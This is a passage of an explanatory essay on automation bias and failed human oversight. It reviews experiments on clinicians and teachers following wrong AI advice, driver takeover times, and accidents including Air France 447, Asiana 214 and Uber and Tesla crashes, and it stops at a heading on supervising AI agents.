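People often see an automated recommendation before they have formed a view. The recommendation then acts as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists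 rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These differences combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm alone.

Once people have an answer, they tend to search for evidence more narrowly. They check whether the suggested answer fits instead of asking what is wrong with the patient or the machine, and a few matching signs may seem enough. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) connects this with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and remember information that supports what one already believes.

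In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tracked how thoroughly people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, and when something broke, the aid named the fault. To verify most diagnoses, a participant had to open two to four readings. Each opened with a mouse click and stayed on the screen for ten seconds, so the computer could record who had checked what. In earlier experiments with much the same task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of the people who had checked everything made the mistake.

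Manzey and colleagues concluded that some of that minority saw the contrary readings and discounted them, while others looked at the readings without taking them in. They also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealing with in-flight icing followed an aid's wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The pilots did so more often when the aid recommended an action than when it only named the kind of icing. Pilots may later remember supporting evidence that was not there, as Mosier's pilots did, which makes the decision seem better founded than it was.

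Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias *weak* when the person never consults the contrary evidence and *strong* when the person attends to it and follows the machine anyway. If most automation bias were weak, the obvious remedy would be to have people examine the case and commit to an answer before they see the machine's output.

### The Marburg heart-sound experiment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a study led from the University of Marburg. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. According to the instructions, the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

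The researchers had in fact set the AI's recommendations by hand. They were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the pictures of the sound waves also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something had broken. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Psychologists call this second kind of procedure *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think for themselves.

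| Block | AI accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.45%, lower than the AI's |
| 2 | 60% | Higher than the AI's, lower than unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | Higher than the AI's, lower than unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 58.33%, higher than the AI's, lower than unaided accuracy |

Unaided accuracy, measured from the answers the second group gave before seeing the recommendation, did not change significantly over the four blocks, even when the pictures no longer matched the sounds. The participants could still judge the recordings about as well as before, and the AI's errors led them away from correct answers. In the last block, every wrong answer matched the AI's, so the over-reliance rate was about 42%, though people would have given some of those wrong answers unaided.

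Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. A person working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants failed to meet the higher standard in the first block and the lower one in the other three.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had got worse. The other 30 did not, even though they had just worked through ten recordings in a row that the AI had classified wrongly.

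Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, that gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that answering first lowers accuracy. People who had already listened and decided still gave up correct answers.

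In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, however, trainee teachers who judged a teaching problem before reading an AI's recommendation were less likely to follow its errors. The AI recommended teaching plans and gave reasons for them, which the trainees could compare with their own plans. The heart-sound system gave only one word, "normal" or "abnormal", so its users could only decide whether to believe it or themselves.

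### Doubting oneself before the machine

The confidence ratings suggest that participants began to doubt their own judgement before they doubted the AI, although only the AI had got worse. On a five-point scale, average confidence in their own classifications fell from 3.39 in the first block to 3.04 in the last, and trust in the AI fell about as much, from 3.40 to 3.03. Among people who answered first, confidence before seeing the recommendation had dropped significantly by the third block, but trust in the AI had done so only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues describe this difference in timing as exploratory. Trust ratings also varied more from person to person, which may have made a fall in trust harder to detect.

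Deferring to the AI was reasonable for someone who believed what the instructions said. Suppose a physician is right with probability h and the AI with probability p, and that they make their mistakes independently. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the AI is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h]

If a physician who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the probability that the AI is right is 0.192/0.224, or 86%. She should change her answer. In general she should defer whenever the AI is more accurate than she is, so her mistake is assuming the AI is still as accurate as it was before it deteriorated.

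She could have noticed the change by counting how often she and the AI disagreed. The denominator of the formula is the chance that they disagree on any one recording. If the AI were 96% accurate, she should expect about 2.2 disagreements in ten recordings. With its actual accuracies, she would average 2.6 in the first block, then 4.4, 5 and 8 in the next three.

However, a rise in disagreements does not show whether the physician or the AI has got worse. She would disagree with the AI five times in ten if its accuracy had fallen to 50%, but also if it were still at 96% and she were guessing. For her to disagree eight times in ten with an AI that was still at 96%, her own accuracy would have to be about 17%, far worse than guessing. So a physician who began with great faith in the AI could blame herself through the third block but could hardly do so in the fourth, which matches the order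 in which confidence and trust fell. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the participants may not have reasoned this way.

Experts also give up sound judgements when nobody deliberately changes the AI's reliability partway through. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, alone and with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment and adopted the AI's. The change improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

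People can also trust an AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. People therefore seem to trust an AI too little when they are overconfident in their own judgement and too much when they lose that confidence, as the listeners in Marburg were losing it.

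### Wrong advice from a language model

Unlike older systems that gave a one-word verdict, language models give reasons in fluent prose, and doctors can choose when to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They could read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for every case but did not have to. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

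About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered reasoning scores on those cases by about 28 points.

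The course did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice, and without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. It shows that they did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, which would be true of almost any adviser people listen to. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a different remedy on 72 physicians.

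### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

In these experiments nobody told the participants whether their answers were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants did get feedback, but it did not correct their misplaced belief in the AI. Physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease, and after each decision they immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity.

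The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

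The physicians' own decisions made the AI's labels look right. They gave an effective drug to more of the patients labeled "highly sensitive", so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who just noticed which patients recovered would have thought the labels were correct. To discover the error, she had to compare only the treated patients, whose recovery rate was the same in both groups.

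That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, with 118 different physicians. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so "highly sensitive" and "low sensitivity" patients got better equally often. Physicians treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct answer for both was zero. On average, each physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw 13 of them recover anyway. A possible explanation comes from earlier research on what psychologists call the illusion of causality. When people often give a treatment and patients often recover, the coincidences are easy to remember and the treatment seems to work.

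Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to follow the AI. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had said whether the AI was experimental or validated, and doctors learn to respect established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the treatment decisions but a weaker one of the ratings, because the physicians were rating how well the drug had worked and had just seen the results.

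### Over-trust, mental shortcuts or false information

Researchers disagree about what causes these errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and lead to ineffective remedies, since the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address every reason people miss errors.

Mosier and Skitka see automation bias mainly as a mental shortcut that saves effort. Parasuraman and Manzey, who use a model of attention to explain both automation bias and complacency, trace the bias to over-trust. Zwaan and colleagues object that the bias may have little to do with automation, because false information from any source may cause the same errors. For example, a physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's notes may also be misled.

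People's reports of their own trust only modestly support the over-trust account. Skitka's students underestimated the aid. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on whom they treated. In Marburg, average trust was never far above the middle of the scale. People can overrate a machine without admitting it on a questionnaire, but an account that relies on unmeasured trust is hard to test.

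The shortcut account explains the life-support experiments well, since most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis there had not done the checking. It is harder to apply to the Marburg participants who answered first and to the pathologists, who had already made the effort when they changed their minds.

The reason people accept a wrong answer may depend on how easy it is to check. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and colleagues found that a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted commission errors (following wrong automated advice) when all the relevant information was easy to see. When people had to look for it, the belief mattered much less than vigilance and effort.

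Most of the medical experiments cannot address the objection about false information. The Marburg study compares wrong AI advice with no advice, and Qazi's trial compares it with correct AI advice, but neither includes the same wrong advice from a human. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run their task with members of the public, without saying that an AI had produced the labels, and found the same pattern. That favours Zwaan's side, although the participants were different people.

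### The same mistake under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the missing comparison between errors attributed to AI and errors attributed to a person in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a study of 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The grade was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for others, which deserved a 2. The researchers told teachers at random that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked what grade the work deserved.

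| Suggested grade of 5 | Average distance from the fair grade: "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade: "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the correction was 0.30 points smaller, or 22% less than when they thought a human had given the grade. For the lenient grade, the AI label made no statistically significant difference. The effect on the harsh grade appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves good with technology. It was close to zero among teachers outside each of these groups, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

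The AI label had an effect, so false information from any source is not the whole explanation. But the label accounted for less than a fifth of the total error. The suggested grade was three points off, and teachers who attributed it to a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade. The AI label added 0.30 points. The rest may come from anchoring on the suggested grade of 5 or from teachers' own ideas about what the work deserved. These can't be separated because no group graded the work without a suggestion.

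Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to the AI's perceived ability. But teachers in their study rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

Results from other tasks conflict. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. Readers who thought an AI had written the message found it no less persuasive. However, these messages argued for a position and did not contradict evidence in front of the readers.

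An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, strongly suggests the opposite. Participants judged from a stranger's record whether he would cooperate in a game, then decided whether to cooperate with him. Among those who thought he was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when advice labelled as AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. This supports the idea that people over-trust AI specifically, though predicting a stranger's move in a game is very different from reading a mammogram, where the evidence can show that the advice is wrong.

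An experiment to separate the three causes would have to give one group wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI, a second group the same advice labelled as coming from a human, and a third group no advice. Comparing the second and third groups would measure the effect of false information, and comparing the first and second would measure the added effect of the AI label. The experiment would also have to vary the effort of checking, by showing some participants the contrary evidence and making others look for it.

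| Main cause | Effect of changing the label from human to AI | Effect of putting contrary evidence in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust in automation | More errors | Many errors remain |
| Mental shortcut | Little change if checking takes the same effort | Most errors disappear |
| False information from any source | Little change | Many errors remain |

The causes could also act together, and the experiment would then show how much each one contributes. Goulas and colleagues varied the label and showed everyone the contrary evidence, with every answer already marked right or wrong. Teachers still left much of the error uncorrected. The effort of checking can hardly be the main reason, because they only had to count to five.

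## Why people take over too late or badly

A driver or pilot has to correct a machine while it is moving, unlike the Greek teachers, who could take as long as they liked to correct a grade. Even the right response may come too late to help. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, act, and regain stable control, all before the damage happens. After a period of passive supervision, people can do each of these steps more slowly or badly.

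| Step | How it fails after a spell of passive supervision |
|---|---|
| Notice | The person is looking elsewhere or no longer expects a fault |
| Understand | The person does not know what the system was doing or which mode it is in |
| Decide | The person has to work out the options from scratch |
| Act | The person's hands and feet are away from the controls |
| Regain control | The person has lost the feel of the machine, so the first corrections may be too large or simply wrong |

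### Out of the loop

Psychologists call supervisors *out of the loop* when they have lost track of what the system is doing and why. They lack *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested whether automation causes this loss. Participants made navigation decisions with varying help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices. Their roles ranged from deciding alone, to receiving advice, to only watching the system decide. Then the expert system failed and everyone had to decide without it.

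After the automation failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had only watched could still perceive the facts of the task but understood them less well, and this loss of understanding was smaller for people who had kept some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People who work out a decision themselves have to build up a picture of the problem, which they don't have to do if they only watch. This is an inference from the pattern of results, but it would explain why telling supervisors to watch the display may not be enough.

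### How long a takeover takes

Researchers on automated driving measure *takeover time*, which runs from a warning or critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

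At 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to take over travels 90 metres before braking. If the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 30²/(2 × 7), or 64 metres, to stop, which makes 154 metres in all. If an obstacle is 154 metres away, a driver who takes four seconds starts braking 30 metres later and hits it at about 74 km/h.

Several conditions changed the average takeover time by more than a second.

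| Comparison within the same studies | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning only | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
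| Long time budget, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a first takeover is better supported. It is worrying because a driver on the road may face a first emergency after months of uneventful driving, whereas participants in an experiment usually know that something is going to happen.

The last row shows that takeover time is partly a matter of choice. Drivers in the slowest study had a 60-second countdown and took over after about 20 seconds, presumably because they saw no need to hurry. One earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that drivers given more time take over more slowly but better. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

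An average takeover time also hides the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could have been much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in a hundred would then need more than 6.8 seconds, during which the car would cover over 200 metres, and one in a thousand would need more than 9 seconds.

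Takeover time doesn't measure how well a driver takes over. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane still records a short time. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so a bad swerve had no consequences for nearly all the participants.

### A sudden handover: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. At 2:10:05, about eight minutes after the captain had left the cockpit, the airspeed readings became wrong. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure speed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep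 an angle and lose lift. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone aboard.

The two copilots of Air France Flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they handled the next steps badly. The pilot flying pulled the nose up and destabilised the flight path, and neither copilot connected the loss of airspeed with the procedure for dealing with it. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was already stalled, and none of the three diagnosed the stall. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

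The stall warning later became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Over-trust explains little of this. The autopilot had disconnected and the crew knew it, so they were not leaving a faulty system in charge. The BEA's summary of the causes lists six events, and reliance on automation is not among them. According to AVweb, neither copilot had any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, which they suddenly had to do. The autopilot normally did that job, and it disconnected just when the instruments were least reliable. Bainbridge had warned of handovers like this one.

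### Mode confusion: Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 with no mechanical failure, struck a seawall at San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that started a climb instead, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally holds the chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

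The pilots had experienced *mode confusion*, in which an operator believes a system is in one mode when it is in another. According to Roger Cox, who worked on the investigation for the NTSB, each of them later told investigators that the autothrottle should have maintained the approach speed.

At 500 feet the airspeed was correct but falling fast, the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Under the airline's rules, the pilots should have abandoned the landing at that point. At about 200 feet they realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so, and three passengers died.

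Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the crew "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", according to the pilots' association AOPA. Their lack of understanding seems to me more important than their over-reliance. The autothrottle worked as its designers intended, so the pilots could have trusted it less and still not known what HOLD meant. Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training both described the system inadequately, which the NTSB counted as a contributing cause, along with fatigue and poor supervision by the instructor on board.

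Over-reliance is a good explanation for why nobody was watching the airspeed. It cannot explain the delay between 200 and 100 feet, because by then the pilots knew the speed was wrong and still had to decide what to do and act. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the accident, concluded that the pilot flying was experienced but lacked critical flying skills.

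### Drivers who looked up too late

The pilots were at least holding the aircraft's controls. In the best-known accidents with automated cars, the person in the driver's seat noticed the danger too late to do anything.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel. Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, from more than 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms.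 The alert for the employee sounded 0.2 seconds before the car struck and killed Herzberg, when it was about four metres from her.

The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The employee had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and the NTSB listed her failure to watch the road first among the causes. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, so safety depended on a single driver staying attentive, and managers rarely reviewed the recordings that could have shown them a driver's complacency.

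Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US accident involving the system, in 2016. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In the weeks before the accident, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, had tested the system and admitted in an email that he kept missing exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

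The NTSB blamed the 2016 crash on the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to over-reliance on automation. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the car driver's trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

Another Tesla driver died in 2018 in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered his car into a barrier between two lanes. He had probably been playing a game on his phone, though he had told his family that Autopilot had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. He knew of this weakness, but he may have been out of the loop in the simplest sense, unaware of where he was on the road.

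The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Autopilot. It found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. These times are longer than the average takeover in the experiments, so the drivers probably lost most of that time at the first step. Crash records omit drivers who intervened successfully, so they cannot show how often supervision fails.

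Kahn and colleagues report that the NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes and concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver. Four months later, the NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

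In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver was using Autopilot and had bent down to look for his dropped phone when his car ran through a junction and killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. In December 2025, a California judge found in a separate case that Tesla had marketed its driver assistance deceptively. If drivers learn what to expect from a product's name, the seller causes some of their over-trust.

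### Whether skills fade

A person who notices a failure in time still needs the skill to take over. The copilots of Air France 447 had never learned the skill they needed. People more commonly fear that operators will lose skills they already have when a machine does the work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

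In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). They found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which was also below the original rate.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The patients also differed, and although the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, there may have been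 other differences. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

I also doubt that "deskilling" is the right word. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passing of time cannot explain the result, because such experienced people's skills would not change much in a few months. The same argument counts against a loss of skill through AI. If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors had more likely become less attentive, as Budzyń and colleagues also suggest, and attention may recover faster than a lost skill.

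A Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
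|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither Norwegian group's odds of finding a polyp changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds at the end were 0.93 times those at the start, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In the Polish study the ratio was 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore consistent with a small decline, but hardly with one as large as Poland's.

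The two studies differ in ways that could matter. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it. They also knew in the last phase that it would not return, whereas the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months, which would be needed to settle the question.

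### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

If people recover badly because they have had too little to do, giving them more to do should help, but it should also make everyday work somewhat less efficient. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the automation in each experiment by how much of the work it did, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

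With more automation, people did better in routine work and had a lower workload. When the automation failed, they did worse and had lower situation awareness. The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since a person who still has to choose must still think about the problem.

In an earlier experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people shared a control task with a computer in various ways. They recovered worst when the computer had been carrying out the actions. Their situation awareness was higher when the computer made the choices, perhaps because they had more attention to spare. The boundary between analysing and choosing may therefore not be the right one for every task.

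Whether the trade-off is worth making depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose more automation improves each routine task by b, makes each failure worse by h, and fails in a share q of tasks. It pays on balance if

(1 − q)b > qh

If automation fails once in 1,000 tasks, it does more harm than good only when the extra harm from that failure exceeds 999 times the gain from each routine task. The harm from an office program's failure is usually below that threshold, but in an aircraft or a power station, one bad recovery can outweigh the gains from thousands of slightly better routine operations.

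Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that complex workplaces show the trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Most of the evidence for it came from students doing simplified tasks in laboratories. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they had licensed operators work through realistic scenarios in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station's control room, with different degrees of automation. The trade-off did not appear. Professional crews have long training, written procedures and colleagues who watch the same plant, and any of these may protect them when automation fails.

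Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had found no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the trade-off. Their objection is reasonable, because if higher automation brings operators no routine benefit, it has probably not relieved them of much thinking, and there is no reason to expect them to recover worse when it fails. But Jamieson and Skraaning's result still counts against applying the laboratory findings directly to control rooms. The Asiana crew shows that training and colleagues do not always protect people, though one accident cannot show how often that protection fails.

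### The price of overruling a machine

Some people fail to intervene because they are too slow, too confused or out of practice. Others may see that the machine is probably wrong but have a personal reason to go along with it.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University on malpractice suits. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives further figures for the first case.

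| What jurors heard about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI had flagged it | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. They were more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled the AI if they learned its error rate. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right.

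The jurors had a reasonable point, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence that a radiologist without AI never had. But the jurors already knew that the AI was right, which the radiologist does not know when she reads the scan. Suppose ten scans in 1,000 show a bleed, and the AI flags nine of them along with 5% of the healthy ones. It then raises about 58 flags, of which nine are correct. A radiologist who dismissed every flag without looking at the scan would be right about 85% of the time, but only the flags she was wrong to dismiss could reach a jury as missed bleeds.

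These were individual verdicts on written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and few real precedents exist. Even so, doctors who hear of such results have reason to be careful about dismissing something the AI has flagged. But they take little legal risk when they find something the AI has missed and order another test, so the fear of being sued should make them accept more false alarms but not more false all-clears.

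In March 2026 Penn State announced a second study of the brain bleed case by some of the same researchers. It found that jurors' view of the radiologist's liability also depended on how the AI fitted into the radiologist's work. According to Bettelheim, double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk, if doctors can find the time. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

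Until such laws exist, a radiologist who believes a flag is wrong can protect herself legally by ordering another scan. Bernstein fears that this kind of defensive medicine will become more common. Patients and insurers pay for the unnecessary tests.

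## What happens when people supervise AI agents

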